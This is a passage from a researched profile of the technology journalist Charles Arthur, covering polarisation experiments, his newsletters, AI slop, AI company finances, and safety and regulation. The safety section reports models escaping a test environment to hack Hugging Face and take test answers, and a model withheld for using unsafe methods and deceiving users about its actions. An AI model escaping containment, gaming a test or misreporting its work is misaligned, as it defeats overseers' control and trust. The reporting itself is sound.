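These results counted against Arthur's argument, but less than they might seem to, because the researchers had replaced one mixture of good and bad material with another. Putting the newest posts first reduced the amount of abuse that people saw on Facebook but increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content.

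In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Both effects were small compared with how much people differ from one another, which is what a standard deviation measures. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The researchers found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them afterwards. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

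However, affective polarisation did not change in either direction. Contrary to Arthur's prediction, X's algorithm altered some people's opinions without making them dislike the other side more. The finding about switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people, who had been avoiding the default feed and may not be typical.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of outrage itself. The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up some users' feeds and down others'. People who saw more of these posts became colder towards the other party and people who saw fewer became warmer,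 in each case by about two degrees on the feeling thermometer.

That experiment showed hostile posts affect people, but did not test whether an algorithm that rewards engagement is to blame. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization (2025)* describes a controlled experiment on that question. Compared with a neutral ranking, personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made the audience more polarised and led people to read more ideologically extreme material. This is the mechanism Arthur described, although the researchers tested rankings they had built themselves, not those of a real platform.

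*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest of the recent experiments. It used five alternative algorithms to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap.

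This effect is very small for any one person, but the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the new algorithms undid roughly two and a half years of growth. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

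Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Arthur's. Hostile posts make people a little more hostile, but nobody has shown that the major platforms' algorithms are a main cause of political division. The effects could be larger than the experiments suggest, because each participant's friends, and the politicians and journalists they followed, kept posting under the ordinary algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect that changing a platform's ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation further, since people would have less reason to write angry posts, but no platform has let anyone test this.

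The same study also cast doubt on Arthur's view of the business model. With the new algorithms, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. X, at least, could apparently make its feed less divisive without losing users' attention.

### Arthur's remedies

Arthur's proposals included hiring more moderators, hiding like counts, making posts harder to share and limiting the size of networks, according to Porchlight's *Social Warming* (2021). He told The Hub that no network should have more than about 250 million users, roughly the size of Twitter. Under that limit, Facebook could keep the United States and Canada, but Europe and the Pacific would need separate networks.

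Arthur proposed the cap because he thought the potential for trouble grows much faster than the number of users. A network of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, and a network of 200 contains 19,900, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of pairs who could fall out. But most of those pairs will never meet, and moderators have to deal with posts, whose number grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. The cap would not have helped in Myanmar either. Myanmar has only about 50 million people, so its own separate Facebook would have been well under the limit and would still have needed moderators who could read Burmese, of whom Facebook had very few. Arthur's proposal to hire more moderators is much better suited to Myanmar, which was his own worst case.

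The evidence that slower sharing would reduce polarisation is also weak, since removing reshared posts altogether had no effect on it in the Meta experiment. Making posts harder to share might still help slow a dangerous rumour.

Arthur's argument about transparency was stronger. He thought it unrealistic to expect officials to understand a recommendation algorithm by inspecting it, and preferred laws about outcomes, though he admitted that outcomes would be hard to measure. The feed experiments have since shown that outsiders can measure some of these outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, did not need X's permission or any knowledge of how its algorithm worked.

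When The Hub's interviewer asked whether social media had been bad for society overall, Arthur said he went back and forth, and settled on "mostly good, but not entirely good". That is much milder than the subtitle of *Social Warming*, *The Dangerous and Polarising Effects of Social Media*.

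## The Overspill, the newsletter and his writing on AI

Since leaving The Guardian's staff, Arthur has published most often on The Overspill, his blog of extracts and comments. He posts an issue every weekday, apart from occasional breaks, and subscribers can get it by email. He published issue 2,759 in early October 2026. At about 235 issues a year, the first would have appeared around the end of 2014, shortly after he left the paper.

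*Start Up No.2759* is typical. It has nine extracts, from publications including the Financial Times, The Atlantic and Wired, below a photograph and a pun ("Adds up", a reference to a story about mathematics). Arthur commented on seven of the extracts, mostly in two or three sentences. He ran the one about internet cables in the Red Sea without comment, and on the other he only thanked the reader who had sent it. The issue ends with an advertisement for *Social Warming* and a corrections line, which read "none notified" that day. The line's heading, "Errata, corrigenda and ai no corrida", includes the title of a 1981 disco hit.

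The corrections line depends on someone noticing a mistake. In No.2755 Arthur queried an analysis by the climate website Carbon Brief, which found that wind and solar power had saved Britain from importing £5.9bn of gas, or more than 100 tanker loads. He wrote that a typical tanker of 15,600 cubic metres could carry about $2m of gas, whereas the analysis implied $59m per tanker. But ocean-going liquefied gas tankers usually hold around 174,000 cubic metres, eleven times his figure, which explains much of the gap. The next four issues reported no errata. Arthur also corrects the articles he quotes. In No.2756 he inserted a note into a BBC report to say who had taken TalkTalk private.

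Some of the comments go back to his older interests. An item in No.2759 reported that Google Maps had started to show live petrol prices from a government database. Arthur called it a "nice use of open data", twenty years after he and Michael Cross started Free Our Data.

He was more surprised by The Atlantic's report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released 377 mathematical proofs by an unnamed AI model. About a third settled conjectures famous across mathematics. Arthur asked whether anyone had expected mathematicians to be the first people AI put "thoroughly out of work", and answered, "Absolutely not." But mathematicians were not out of work. The article described their fears about how to train younger colleagues and what would be left to discover, and OpenAI had promised to pay mathematicians to study the results.

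### The 2022 essay

Arthur makes his longer arguments about AI in his newsletter, *Social Warming by Charles Arthur*. Reletter lists 124 issues, all free, the first from about 2020 and the latest from about October 2025. He published the essay that has lasted best, *The approaching tsunami of addictive AI-created content will overwhelm us*, in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

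He opened with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. He wrote that Lee won one game of seven, but the match had five games and Lee lost 4–1. Arthur was interested in the program's 37th move in the second game, which astonished everyone watching because no human expert would have considered it. He thought machines might make similar discoveries about how to hold people's attention.

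Arthur then listed existing technologies and asked what would happen if someone combined them. TikTok's recommendation algorithm learned what would keep a person watching from the videos they paused on or swiped past, and he thought it needed only a few hours. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, produced prose that he found hard to tell from most people's. Midjourney turned a short description into a picture good enough for a book cover. An early tool could make video from text, and he thought it might be as good at video in a few years as Midjourney was at pictures.

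The last important part was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One makes pictures and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones, and the first improves until the second no longer can. Arthur suggested having GPT-3 write descriptions, Midjourney draw pictures from them, and GANs select the pictures people would like. Once that worked, somebody could do the same with video.

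A GAN would have been the wrong tool for selecting what holds attention, because it learns what looks real, and a picture can look real and still be dull. Selecting for attention requires records of what people have watched, which recommendation algorithms already have. The comparison with Go has a similar weakness. AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times without human feedback because the rules of Go determine the winner, but a program that makes videos has to wait for people to react to them.

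Some of his evidence was shaky as well. Arthur wrote that the average TikTok user spent 52 minutes a day on it and that 60 per cent of users spent more than ten hours a week. The average comes to about six hours a week, and the heavy users alone would account for nearly all of that, leaving the other 40 per cent with an average of about ten minutes a week. The two figures can hardly both be right, especially as he also wrote that 90 per cent of users opened TikTok every day.

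None of this affected his main point, which was about scale. He compared technologies to trees, and wrote that it is easy to understand one tree but very hard to imagine how a forest will change the landscape. Phones with e-mail had at first seemed like a way to leave the office, and then led to app stores and Uber.

Arthur predicted that software would generate a huge and growing share of what people watched, looked at and read, and that they would be "more and more happy about it". He expected good work by humans to command a premium. He also thought people would start calling social networks content networks, because users would follow material instead of friends. He was unsure how this would affect social warming. It might make people more divided, or it might shut each of them in a private world where nothing disturbed them except when their attention flagged.

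Sam Lessin, a former Facebook executive, was thinking along similar lines. His five-step history of online entertainment ended with AI-made material replacing videos by people, and Belshaw discussed it alongside Arthur's essay in *Lessin's five steps and the coming AI apocalypse*. Arthur's essay is more useful as a forecast because he named the parts and gave reasons why they would fit together.

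### Slop and chatbots, 2024 and 2025

In autumn 2024 Arthur returned to the subject in the newsletter and decided that the wave was arriving. By then people called the material AI slop, which he explained as AI's version of spam, huge quantities of machine-generated content made only to attract attention and, if possible, make money from it.

Arthur pointed to Facebook, which was becoming notorious for slop. People who posted slop on TikTok had told researchers that the platform rewarded them for following trends, posting often and not looking too polished, all of which suited cheap AI video. Mark Zuckerberg had just announced that Instagram would put AI-made pictures into the feeds of users who agreed to it. Arthur thought this was a turning point because a platform was now making the material itself.

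In the essay, Arthur also admitted that he found AI-made videos of the chef Gordon Ramsay enthralling. Each moment followed from the one before, but the whole made no sense, as in a dream, and people's feet might turn into rockets. He disliked what AI was doing to the internet, but his own reaction was good evidence for his forecast that people would enjoy what it made.

Reletter lists three more of Arthur's posts on AI from 2025. *King Canute announces fabulous new policies to stop tide of AI slop* began with Veo 3, Google's video generator, which was already inspiring people on YouTube. *Retraining Pandora's Chinese Box* was about news stories in which a chatbot "helpfully assists person to go mad". Arthur wrote that some people believed chatbots were telling them the mysteries of the universe, while most thought the same output was junk. *Oh no: chatbots suffer from social warming too*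 combined his two main subjects and suggested that bots might do politics just as humans do.

The title of that last post fits an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, though he may have had another study in mind. The researchers put 500 chatbots running on an OpenAI model on a simple social network and gave each a political affiliation. Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* reported that the bots sorted themselves into echo chambers by affiliation. According to ZME Science, the bots also amplified extreme voices and rewarded the most partisan posts, although the network had no advertising or recommendation algorithm.

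If the same is true of people, letting them choose whom to follow and what to share may be enough to cause trouble. That would count against Arthur's account of social warming, in which he blamed mainly the algorithms. But language models learn from human writing, including years of arguments on real social networks, so the bots may have been imitating behaviour that algorithms had encouraged, and the experiment can't rule this out.

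### How the 2022 forecasts have held up

Arthur was right about the quantity. *The Internet Is Filling Up With Slop. Does Anyone Actually Care?* (tobygeeksout, 2026) reports that Kapwing, a video-editing software company, looked at the first 500 short videos YouTube showed to a new account and counted 104 of them (21 per cent) as AI slop. YouTube had no viewing history on which to base its recommendations, so regular users may see more or less.

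Estimates for text are higher but less reliable. Substack head Chris Best wrote that as much as 40 per cent of the text on some social platforms was AI-made, in a post that Arthur excerpted in *Start Up No.2713*. The figure came from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI writing, and the post announced a partnership with the company. Research papers are easier to count. Submissions to arXiv, the main archive for papers that have not been peer reviewed, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. AI drove much of the increase, and arXiv responded by limiting each researcher to two papers a month.

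So machine-made material is now a large part of the internet, though well short of all of it. Arthur wrote in *Start Up No.2711* in July 2026 that slop was "completely blanketing the internet now", a stronger claim than these figures support.

The forecast that people would be happy about it looks much weaker. Merriam-Webster, the American Dialect Society and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary all chose "slop", a derogatory term, as their word of the year for 2025, as tobygeeksout noted. According to Platformer's *Notes on the third era of slop*, some platforms have turned against AI-made content while others embrace it. Substack now lets readers check whether a person probably wrote a post. Best objected mainly to the deception, since readers give their attention to something believing that a person wrote it.

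People do watch a lot of slop, as Arthur expected, but they can watch it without being glad it exists. He had made much the same point about YouTube in *Social Warming*. By October 2026, OpenAI had launched Dots, AI assistants that could turn an interview into clips and social media posts. Arthur now predicted that people would be overwhelmed by such posts, ignore them and look for "the surprising, the odd, the human ones".

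That is close to his forecast of a premium on human work, which has partly come true in a way he didn't foresee. AI companies are buying large numbers of old printed books to train their models, because books from before 2022 contain no chatbot text. Arthur noted reports of second-hand bookshops that had their best weeks ever and only later realised the buyers were AI companies.

Most human writers have benefited little from this premium. In 2024 Arthur linked the closure of iMore, a website about Apple products, to slop and the loss of visitors from search engines. Two years later Android Central, a similar site about Android phones, laid off its remaining staff. Google had begun paying about 100 publishers whose work appeared in its AI-written answers, but several small and medium-sized ones said the payments were roughly a thousandth of their advertising revenue. Arthur suspected that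 small technology sites that depended on search traffic were "hitting a wall". A site may need readers who come to it directly, as subscribers to The Overspill do.

His prediction about vocabulary was wrong. People still say "social networks", and Arthur uses the term himself in the advertisement at the bottom of every issue of The Overspill, which includes the question "Why do social networks drive us a little mad?"

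### AI companies

Arthur's comments on AI companies in 2026 are mostly sceptical, particularly about their finances. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50bn, about $20bn less than investors had been led to think. Arthur called it "a good amount of money" but asked whether it would cover the company's costs, bonds and data centres.

He was harsher about Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which was preparing to go public. Its prospectus, seen by Reuters, showed revenue of nearly $4.6bn in 2025, an operating loss of more than $8bn and plans to spend $518bn on computing in the coming years. Arthur contrasted Google, which was very profitable when it went public and later thrived, with Netscape, which was losing money when it went public and later sank. He wrote that if Anthropic thought it could issue half a trillion dollars of debt, "it should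 think again".

The planned spending was more than a hundred times Anthropic's revenue for 2025, so he had reason to worry. But Anthropic could pay for some of the $518bn in spending obligations from sales, which had grown twelvefold in a year, or by selling shares. Two examples also prove little about loss-making companies, and Amazon was losing money when it went public in 1997.

Arthur can be quick to side against AI companies. When Anthropic announced that its AI had discovered new enzymes, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Anthropic's models. A mathematician had raised a similar worry about OpenAI. Arthur commented, "Once would be accident, twice looks like a pattern." Anthropic said it had not trained its model on users' conversations, and Mestre had only suggested that it might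 have. Both suspicions were unproven, so they were weak evidence of a pattern.

He also doubts that the models are intelligent. Two academics wrote in The Atlantic about a model that typed "ARGH" when it got stuck on a mathematics problem, and suggested that such words might help it mark mistakes and change course. Arthur called this "mimicking intelligence rather than being intelligent" and compared it to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write correct answers in Chinese.

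Searle's argument is about whether the person in the room understands anything, however good the answers are, so it is no guide to what AI can do. In the next issue, Arthur pointed out that an OpenAI model deserved the credit for breaking a French military cipher from 1809. The model took about six hours to decipher a letter that nobody had managed to read for 217 years.

### Safety and regulation

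In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. They worked out that Hugging Face held the answers to the test and took them from its database.

Arthur blamed this on "poorly stated goals". The models had to get the highest score they could, and they had learned that humans in that position would attack the scoring system. He warned that people could be hurt or killed if nobody set limits on what such systems may do. He wrote that the world needed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human, but didn't know how to implement them.

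He had given the same explanation in *Social Warming* for the program that landed planes by killing the pilots, and it fits. But OpenAI had tried to set a limit by isolating the test environment, and the models found a way out. A better goal and better security would both have helped. Asimov's laws are also an odd remedy, since in many of his stories robots follow them and still do something nobody wanted.

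Arthur wrote about goals again at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks by itself, but more willing to use unsafe methods and to deceive users about what it had done. Arthur compared OpenAI to a company that finds its plutonium a bit too strong and decides to water it down before selling it. More seriously, he wrote that it was getting harder to make something that pursues the goal you set without pursuing it too hard, which is a good summary of the trade-off OpenAI had reported.

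He blamed management too. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored two employees who warned, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly during testing. Arthur wrote that OpenAI looked as if it was "playing with fire" and had no system for putting fires out. At other times he has been more suspicious of warnings about AI's dangers. When Google withheld Gemini 4 from the public, he joked that AI companies were competing to convince everyone that their models were the most dangerous, like rival dinosaur breeders in Jurassic Park.

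These remarks are the nearest Arthur has come to discussing alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he has not set out a position on it. They concern hacking, injury and careless companies, and none of them discusses whether AI could cause human extinction. His choice of articles doesn't make his views on either subject clear. When David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called for AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, Arthur published a long extract and added only that the link was free to read.

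He is more definite about regulation, at least in particular cases. He congratulated Norway for proposing a temporary ban on AI glasses in places such as schools and beaches, because governments rarely keep up with new technology. He also liked the British law on insuring driverless cars, under which one insurer covers the car whether a person or the software is driving. The insurer pays anyone who is hurt, then claims the money back from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. Arthur thought the United States needed a similar law but was unlikely to get one. The British law fits his argument about social networks in *Social Warming*, since nobody has to understand the software before the victim gets paid.
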